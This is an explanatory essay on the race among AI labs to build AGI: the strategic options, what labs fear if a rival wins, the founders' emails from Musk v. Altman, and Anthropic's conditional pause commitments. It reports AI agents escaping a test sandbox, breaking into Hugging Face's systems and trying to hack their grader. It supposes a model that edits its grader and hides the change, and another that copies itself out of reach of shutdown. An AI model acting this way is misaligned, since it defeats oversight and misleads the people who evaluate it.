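# When a rival may build AGI first: why a leading AI lab fears it, and whether to lead, race, yield or slow down together

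## The competitors, the goal and the choice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A handful of American companies and several Chinese ones are trying to build it, and each has to decide how to respond to the others. A company that believes it works more carefully than its rivals has a reason to try to build AGI first, which also gives it a reason to hurry. In September 2026 the heads of four of the American companies agreed within days of one another that AI might be advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*), but all four companies are still trying to build AGI.

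### Four terms

The definition of AGI above is loose, and the labs do not share a tighter one. OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets an economic standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires a system to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0 to 100 percent on the kind of test batteries psychologists give to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels of AGI in 2023, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on them, describes a continuum with no single endpoint.

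GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, illustrates what "general" means in artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI says it can lay out a printed circuit board, build a city scene in 3D and draft a tax return from a wage statement. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do none of these things. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Others disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes a Google vice president who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, and an AGI pioneer, Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet to learn what it knows. So people may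 never agree on who reached AGI first.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether the system tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it behaves reasonably when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unlike anything in its training. The best-known failure of 2026 happened at OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist. That summer, a group of the company's AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) escaped from a sealed test environment and, without being asked to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Pachocki reports that the agents did keep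 to a boundary against manipulating human beings but ignored others that should have applied just as much. Alignment can hold in some respects and fail in others, so a developer who checks only the respects in which it holds will miss the failures.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. For most of the time since then there was no evidence for it, but now there is a little. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports these figures but cautions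 that people still choose the problems and judge the results, so the process is not fully automated. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance of a model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower or dictate to everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the usual illustration is the atomic bomb. Only the United States had the weapon from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, and Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* recalls serious talk of exploiting the monopoly while it lasted. It is doubtful that this lead was decisive. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of the online reading group that Katja Grace (2014) ran on Bostrom's book, one participant objected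 that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a great part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would hardly have finished it. An AI lab also looks more like a small group inside the bomb project than like the United States, and Grace wrote that such a group would have found it hard to dominate the world with the bomb even if the country could have.

### The labs

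A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI, run by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini; Demis Hassabis co-founded the original DeepMind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also trains its own models. The leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; the AI division of the online retailer Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; and the start-up Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

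The competitors are not evenly matched. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto treats Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders and considers the rest unlikely to catch up. Knowledge also moves between the labs. Fortune (2026) described a stream of well-known researchers leaving Google DeepMind, many of them for Anthropic or OpenAI, and people who change employers take much of what they know with them. Money adds to the pressure. According to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing in September 2026 to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale.

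### What it means to be first

Product launches are a poor guide to which lab is ahead, though outsiders usually rely on them, because a lab can hold a model for weeks or months before anyone outside can use it. OpenAI was already running training experiments on Astra-class models in July 2026, more than six weeks before Astra's release. It slowed the release to add safety tests once it saw that the model might be able to break into well-defended computer systems unaided, and then gave a limited set of organisations access before its ordinary customers. Anthropic's chart of its progress marks both the date its staff got access to Mythos Preview and the date of its release. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that an "internal model" had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium Prize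 problems in mathematics. Mondaq's *Special Edition* lists the proof among the events of that week.

So a lab may be first to train a system but second to release one. It may also be first to automate AI research, which need not involve a product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Being first to automate research may matter most to the rivalry between labs. Releasing a model brings in customers, but it also shows competitors what is possible. Automating research could speed up everything the lab does afterwards, and rivals might not know it had happened.

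A lab's lead is best measured as the time a rival would need to match what the lab has now, including its unreleased work. This is hard to estimate because the lab cannot see the rival's unreleased work.

### Two labs, four months apart

Suppose lab A leads lab B by four months. A has just trained a model that could take over most of its researchers' work. A has told nobody outside the lab, so B knows only that A has gone quiet. In testing, the model sometimes changes the program that grades it and omits the change from its report. A's safety team thinks it can find the cause and retrain the model in three months.

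A could lead carefully. It would keep the model out of research for three months, repair it, and continue with one month of its lead left. This is spending a lead, which means using time gained over rivals for safety work instead of further capability. But if the repair takes six months, B catches up after four, possibly with a model that has the same fault, and A has to decide again from a worse position. Amodei is the best-known defender of this course. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", by which he means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to match, and he denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

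Or A could race. Racing is going faster, or taking fewer precautions, than a lab would if it had no rival. Here A trains the model to leave the grader alone in the situations where testers caught it, and puts it to work on its successor the same week. Three months later A's lead might be six months or eight, but it would have a successor designed by a model whose fault nobody has explained. B can race too, and is more tempted to, since skipping its own tests is the easiest way to win back four months. Lab leaders rarely defend racing under that name. Pachocki calls racing forward at all costs absurd, but he thinks there is one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, which is that the world will need them to defend against other people's AI.

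Yielding means giving up the attempt to be first, by stopping, assisting a rival or merging with it. It is a more natural choice for B than for A. If B stops chasing and lends A its researchers and computers, A can spend six months on the repair with nobody close behind. OpenAI promised something similar in its Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. A could yield too, but if it only stops, B will have an equivalent model in four months and face the same decision. Anthropic makes this objection to a pause by one lab, which it thinks would mostly change which lab is ahead. Whether that is a loss depends on how careful B is.

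Finally, A and B could slow down together. Each agrees not to let such a model do research until outside evaluators, working inside both companies, confirm that it passes the same tests. If that takes six months, A is still about four months ahead afterward. The arrangement fails if B trains in secret or if another lab, C, never signed. This approach is now called pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of the frontier labs, eventually 1,386 of them, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

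Martin compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, as does Axios in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The comparison is slightly off because in the textbook dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so proof that the other is cooperating changes nothing. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. If that is true of both Anthropic and its rivals, the main obstacle is proving that the others have slowed down. Otherwise, better inspection will not be enough, and someone would have to change what the labs stand to gain by carrying on.

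A real lab can choose more than one of these options. Amodei wants to stay ahead and also wants everyone to slow down, and these goals are compatible as long as the others agree to slow down.

### Companies and states

People also use the word "race" for a contest between countries, chiefly the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the contest as a game between two states, a frontrunner that has room to pause and a laggard with a motive to cut corners. One race can change without much effect on the other. If Google DeepMind stopped competing and let Anthropic use its staff and computers, the race between companies would change completely, but the American position against China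 would hardly change. Companies and governments also have different options. Two companies can merge, which two great powers will not do, while a government can pass laws and sign treaties.

The race between states also makes it harder for the labs to slow down. Alberto recounts that when the lab heads called for a slower pace in September, President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The labs also cite this race in their own arguments. Amodei rejects an outright pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

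From here on, the decision in question is the company's, and governments matter where they affect it, sometimes greatly. For example, A and B may both want to slow down but be unable to agree to it on their own because, as Amodei points out, some of the most useful kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

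## What a lab fears if a rival gets there first

A lab that expects a rival to build AGI first can fear four outcomes. The rival might lose control of its system. It might keep control and use the system to take power. An authoritarian state might get the system. Or the lab might lose its revenue, its staff and any say in what happens next. People at the labs often don't distinguish between these fears, but the fears call for different responses, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

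Much of the evidence about these fears is private correspondence that came out through a lawsuit. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. He sued in 2024, alleging that the company had betrayed its non-profit mission. On May 18, 2026, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the trial is useful here mainly for its exhibits. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes them, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces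 many of the founders' emails in full. The two sides chose what to put in evidence, so this is not a balanced sample, but the founders wrote most of it years before the lawsuit.

### A careless rival

Suppose a rival trains a system that can do most of its researchers' work, but tests it only briefly to save time. The system has learned to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, but it behaves well in the tests. The rival gives it computers, money and a part in training its successor. By the time its behaviour reveals the problem, it has copied itself to places where nobody can shut it down. The harm then falls on everyone, including more careful labs. The Hugging Face break-in resembled the early steps of this scenario on a small scale.

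Musk says this fear led to the creation of OpenAI. He testified that he once asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for minding. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) dates the conversation to 2015. The testimony contains only Musk's account of the conversation, and he was trying to win the case.

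Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, had the same fear about OpenAI. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to give away its research was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever explained the reasoning to his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly at some point, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and concluded that OpenAI should share less as AI got closer. Musk replied "Yup". Within a month of OpenAI's launch, the leaders of each lab had reason to think the other lab was reckless.

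A rival's carelessness is not enough to justify beating it, because the lab's own system could go wrong too. If a lab puts the rival's chance of losing control at 20 percent and its own at 15 percent, getting there first reduces the risk by 5 percentage points. If hurrying raises its own chance to 20 percent, getting there first does not reduce the risk at all. In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race.

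### A rival that takes power

A lab may fear that a rival will solve alignment and use an AGI that follows its orders to seize power. Ordinarily, anyone who wants to seize power needs thousands of people to carry out the plan, and some of them will refuse or talk to a journalist. A system that can do their work removes that obstacle. Its owner could also make more money than anyone else, argue more persuasively and build better weapons. People disagree about whether the rival's lead would last, but if it lasted long enough, nobody could take the power back. Better alignment makes this outcome easier, so a lab that worries only about accidents will overlook it.

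Musk also had this fear from the start. In November 2015 he proposed calling the new lab "Freemind", to contrast it with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Three months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence in those emails that Hassabis had this philosophy.

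By 2017 Musk's co-founders at OpenAI feared that he, like Demis Hassabis, could use AGI to become a dictator. OpenAI needed far more money than donors would give, and the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half of it. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly, and on a board of sixteen he would have had about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman did not think that was safe enough. On September 20 they wrote to him and Altman that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They added, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They therefore thought it a bad idea to create a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them that their power to leave would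 protect them. They disagreed, because the company would matter more than any individual in it once it was really on track to AGI. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough, and he left the board the following February.

I think the most important thing about that email is that it does not depend on Musk being a bad person.

Sutskever and Brockman objected to anyone holding the position, so their objection applies to any lab, including their own. Altman made a similar point in April 2026, in a blog post he wrote after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He said the contest over AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. The ring is the idea of being the one to control AGI, rather than AGI itself. His remedy was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the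 ring", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*. He also wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk unilateral control.

A lab can believe all of this and still try to win, reasoning that it will share the technology afterwards. Everyone else then has to trust it to do so. Altman's first plan, from June 2015, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious, and he proposed himself and Musk as two of them.

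### An authoritarian state

A government that does not answer to voters or courts could get AGI by building it in its own lab, taking over a company on its territory, or stealing it from abroad. It could then use AGI to watch its citizens and replace the police, soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse an order. It might also gain a military advantage that other countries could not match.

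This fear appears in the founders' emails in July 2017. Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about Beijing's plans for AI and commented that "they will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought it might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018 that also made hardware, and turn into a government project at an unspecified date.

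Musk was worried about theft, and speed is a poor defence against theft. If a lab with weak security builds AGI first, others could steal it. Speed makes more sense against a state that is building its own system, if the state is really trying to get there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke it into starting. Even if China is racing, that is a reason for an American lab to want some American lab to lead, not necessarily itself. Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build AI first gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead of DeepSeek, but little reason to stay ahead of OpenAI.

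### Coming second

The last fear, a more ordinary one, is that the lab will lose its business. If a rival releases a clearly better model, customers move to it, investors notice, and the lab can no longer pay for the computers it needs to catch up. Its best researchers leave for more interesting work elsewhere. After a year or two, officials stop asking for its opinion and competitors stop caring how it tests its models, so even if it was right about safety, it can do little about it.

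OpenAI's founders felt this pressure from the day it launched. That morning, in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In January 2018 Musk wrote that the lab was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, noted that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and were perhaps twice that by then. Google's parent company earned about $20 billion a year and could easily afford this. By December Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at 0% unless it changed dramatically.

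He was wrong about the outcome but may have been right about the need for money. OpenAI did change dramatically, setting up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put in billions. In October 2020 Altman defended that arrangement to Musk, saying there was no other way to "hold a candle to DeepMind".

### Telling the fears apart from inside

Loss of control, a seizure of power or an authoritarian AGI would harm the general public. Falling behind a rival mostly hurts a lab's own investors and employees, and it hurts the public only if the lab would have handled AGI better than the rival.

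The lab has trouble knowing which of these motives is driving it, because they lead to the same actions. A company that wants to protect the world from a careless rival needs money, computers and the best researchers, and so does a company that wants to be rich. For example, Brockman wrote in a January 2018 email that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety. He may well have meant this, but he was also describing how a small lab could compete with Google.

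In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control of AGI because they thought their equity was good enough. They admitted this only when the negotiation was about to collapse.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter either. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had exploited a charity to get rich, and the defendants answered that Musk had sued to help xAI, the competing lab he launched in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Both accusations could be true. The people who founded Anthropic had mixed motives too, which does not make their safety concerns insincere. They left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety and after quarrels over power and credit, according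 to To Vima. Amodei had repeatedly felt sidelined and had once been left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach*.

A lab can test whether it fears for the world or for itself by imagining that the rival about to win is just as careful and trustworthy as it is. Its fear for the world should then mostly disappear, but its fear for the company should remain. While still at OpenAI, Amodei argued for the promise in its Charter to yield to a safer project, and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, according to Tech Brew. Someone who mainly wanted OpenAI to win would not have asked for that, so this is some evidence that he then feared more for the world. But a lab can always cheat on the test by deciding that no actual rival is careful enough.

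### Each distrusted lab gets a competitor

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have similar origins. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, and Amodei and his colleagues started Anthropic because they had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders. According to OpenAI, Musk said when he left that there needed to be a relevant competitor to Google. That November he told a friend that he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a counterweight and would try to create one through Tesla instead, to "keep Google honest". By May 2023 he was also worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI" through its deal with OpenAI, and he launched xAI the same year. The exhibits contain clearer evidence of why he turned to Tesla than of why he started xAI, so attributing xAI to the same distrust is partly an inference.

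People who distrust a lab have options besides starting a new company. The founders could have spent their effort on regulation. In 2015 Altman was preparing a letter calling for it, but he suggested to Musk that they wait to release it until their own lab got going. They could also have tried to slow down the lab they distrusted. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, told him there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk replied that he doubted he could do so in a meaningful way, and he was probably right. Distrust may lead to new companies because a rich or talented person has little power over a lab they distrust but can start another one.

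### "If it's going to happen anyway"

The founders' defence is that AGI was coming whatever they did. In his first email to Musk on the subject, on May 25, 2015, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The reasoning is that somebody will build AGI, it matters who does, and the founders would do it better than the people now in front, so they should build it. Amodei defends the claim that it matters who builds AGI. He argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed, because they depend on how carefully developers train and test their systems.

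The emails contain a decent case for the claim that nobody could have stopped it. Sutskever argued in 2017 that researchers would find the right algorithms once computers were fast enough. Karpathy thought the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that competitors could copy any published advance almost immediately. If they were right, the absence of any one lab would have made little difference.

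Even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, a new lab that brings it forward by three years gives everyone working on alignment three fewer years. Rivals can also use the new lab's methods. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, as good news, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run an obstacle course. OpenAI was less than two years old and already supplying methods to the lab it was meant to counterbalance. Six months later, Karpathy warned Musk that a lab that published its research but could not seriously compete might be making things worse by helping Google for free.

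AI leaders have also disagreed about who counts as "someone worse". Musk thought it was Hassabis, Hassabis thought OpenAI was being dangerous, and OpenAI's founders came to worry about Musk. Each could use the argument against the others, but they cannot all have been the safest choice to build AGI.

OpenAI was founded to restrain Google, and it did prevent the outcome that Musk predicted in 2018. Google does not have the field to itself, which is a real achievement if the main danger was a single company with sole control of AGI. But OpenAI's founding also made the contest faster and more crowded. By July 2017 Sutskever was writing that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI also gave Microsoft, a second technology giant, a way into the contest. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires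 are terrified*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that his company had been watching DeepMind's breakthroughs and waiting to see how it could take part.

Having more labs lowers the chance that one of them rules the world but raises the chance that one of them has an accident. If each lab that reaches AGI has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one lab does so is about 19 percent with four labs (1 − 0.95⁴). Brockman gave the best reply in 2016, when he told a fact-checker that many agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That might work against a bad actor whom the others can see coming, but it works less well if nobody can recover from the first serious accident, or if the labs cut corners because the race is so close.

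Anthropic is a harder case. OpenAI and Google were already competing when it began, so its founding probably changed the pace less than OpenAI's had. Anthropic also planned to improve the other labs through a "race to the top". Other labs did adopt safety frameworks like Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic was the cause, since all the labs faced the same pressure from regulators. He also describes Anthropic, five years after its founding, as one of the most aggressive companies in scaling up AI.

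The case is weakest for xAI. Musk complained that OpenAI had become a profit-seeking company under the influence of a larger one, but xAI is also a profit-seeking company and belongs to SpaceX. It became another competitor, and neither the testimony nor the exhibits show that other labs adopted a safety practice from it.

The defence that someone else will build AGI anyway is stronger for an existing lab than it was for any of these founders. In 2015 Altman had to guess whether AGI would arrive on the same schedule without OpenAI. Today several companies are close enough to the frontier that if one closed, the others would carry on and hire its staff. Someone else would almost certainly build AGI, but the lab still has to show that a rival would be worse.

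## The case for staying in front in order to be careful

Defenders of staying in front argue that their rivals would do worse, and also that a careful lab can do things for safety at the front of the field that it could not do from further back. They think these things help even if another company reaches AGI first. Anthropic, the main example, has written this argument into a published safety policy and accepted some delay for its sake in November 2026, so its conduct is a partial test of the argument.

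### What a lead is good for

A lab that stays in front has access to the strongest models. If a dangerous behaviour first appears in models of a certain ability, only the labs that have such models can study it early, with the freedom to look inside them and retrain them. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, says the company's safety work depends "in large part on our access to frontier technology". The company could lose that access by, for example, running short of computers, botching a large training run or missing a change in methods. A lab that thinks like this will count much of its commercial work as preparation for safety work. That may be right, but it will make it hard for the lab to notice when it is merely competing.

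A leading lab can also change how its competitors behave, which is what Amodei means by the race to the top. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to match its practices if those practices attract the best staff. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. For example, if three engineers tell Google that they chose Anthropic because it lets outsiders test its models, Google learns that it is losing engineers by not doing the same. Amodei thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

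The evidence for the hiring mechanism is Amodei's own account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it may give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them.

There is better evidence that other labs copied Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Eleven other companies had done so by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI. The first imitators adopted their frameworks well before California, New York and the European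 Union began to require them. That weakens Dubach's point that regulation could explain the imitation, though labs can also respond to laws they expect.

Finally, a lab that is ahead can stop for a time without falling behind. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A lab with no lead would have been well behind after those four months.

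Amodei insists that a race to the top is different from a rush to build safe AI first. In a rush, a lab's caution helps only if that lab wins, and each week of testing makes winning less likely. In a race to the top, caution helps as soon as another lab copies it, so Anthropic could lose and still have made the winner safer. Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy also works for a company that is not leading, though less powerfully.

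The distinction is harder to keep in practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of Anthropic's failings by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The list includes a comment Calvin attributes to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place", which is much closer to the view Amodei rejects. Amodei himself opposes a pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is also an argument about who finishes first.

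### From a promise to pause to a conditional one

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted its precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones, such as a model that might help someone with modest training make a biological weapon. If Anthropic's models reached a new level before its precautions did, the policy said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

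The promise did some good. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says it made staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. To meet ASL-3, staff built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 precautions in May 2025 and found the burden manageable.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of the policy. Its main reason was that safety at the frontier is a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all the labs were careful, but a lab that is careful alone bears the burden and gets little of the benefit. If one developer paused and the others did not, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan,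 its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also had practical reasons. It had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, but often it could not tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. No single company could take some of the later precautions alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was not currently possible. Williams and Freund add that a lab that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it.

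Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund found an escape clause in a footnote, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its precautions if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent precautions. Anthropic now starts from weaker precautions instead, and strengthens them if its rivals are careful or far behind.

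Anthropic still has some commitments that do not depend on what anyone else does. It will maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It will also set itself public safety goals, though it does not treat these as hard commitments. It has met at least one of them early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of defeating its own biological-weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try, and that it finished in October 2026.

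### Three promises that depend on rivals

The rest of the old promise remains in Appendix A of the policy as three competitor-contingent commitments, which are safety promises whose force depends on what rival labs do. The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Scenario | Trigger | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
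| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better precaution, which Anthropic could adopt for similar effort or less | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

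The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. In this second case, automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

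Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a lab would need an 81-fold gain in a single year to double its rate, rather than an 18-fold one.

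Anthropic has had trouble settling this definition. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the test as whether a model could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one. Anthropic changed the test in April and again in July, when it excluded cases where AI tools only keep a slowing field moving at a steady pace. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, appears to be the latest. In November Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

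Here is an imaginary case in which the lead clause applies. In March, Anthropic trains a model that could do the work of all its researchers at twice their cost. Outside evaluators with access to every rival report that nobody else will have such a model before November. Anthropic cannot yet show that training has not given the model a dangerous goal, so it has to delay. If it can show that by July, it goes ahead with four months of its lead left.

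Suppose instead that the evaluators report in May that a rival will have an equivalent model in June. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so the clause lapses, although nobody has answered the question about the model's goals. If the rival and every other lab near that level can make a strong argument for safety, the second commitment applies and Anthropic must keep waiting until it matches them. If the rival is careless, neither commitment applies and Anthropic may go ahead.

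Anthropic's promises bind it most tightly when its rivals are careful or far behind, and hardly at all when a careless rival is close, which is the situation a lab like Anthropic says it fears. For that situation it has promised only to use its judgement. It adds in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its three commitments do not cover. If it justified going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other labs were already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would also have to approve the report that made the argument.

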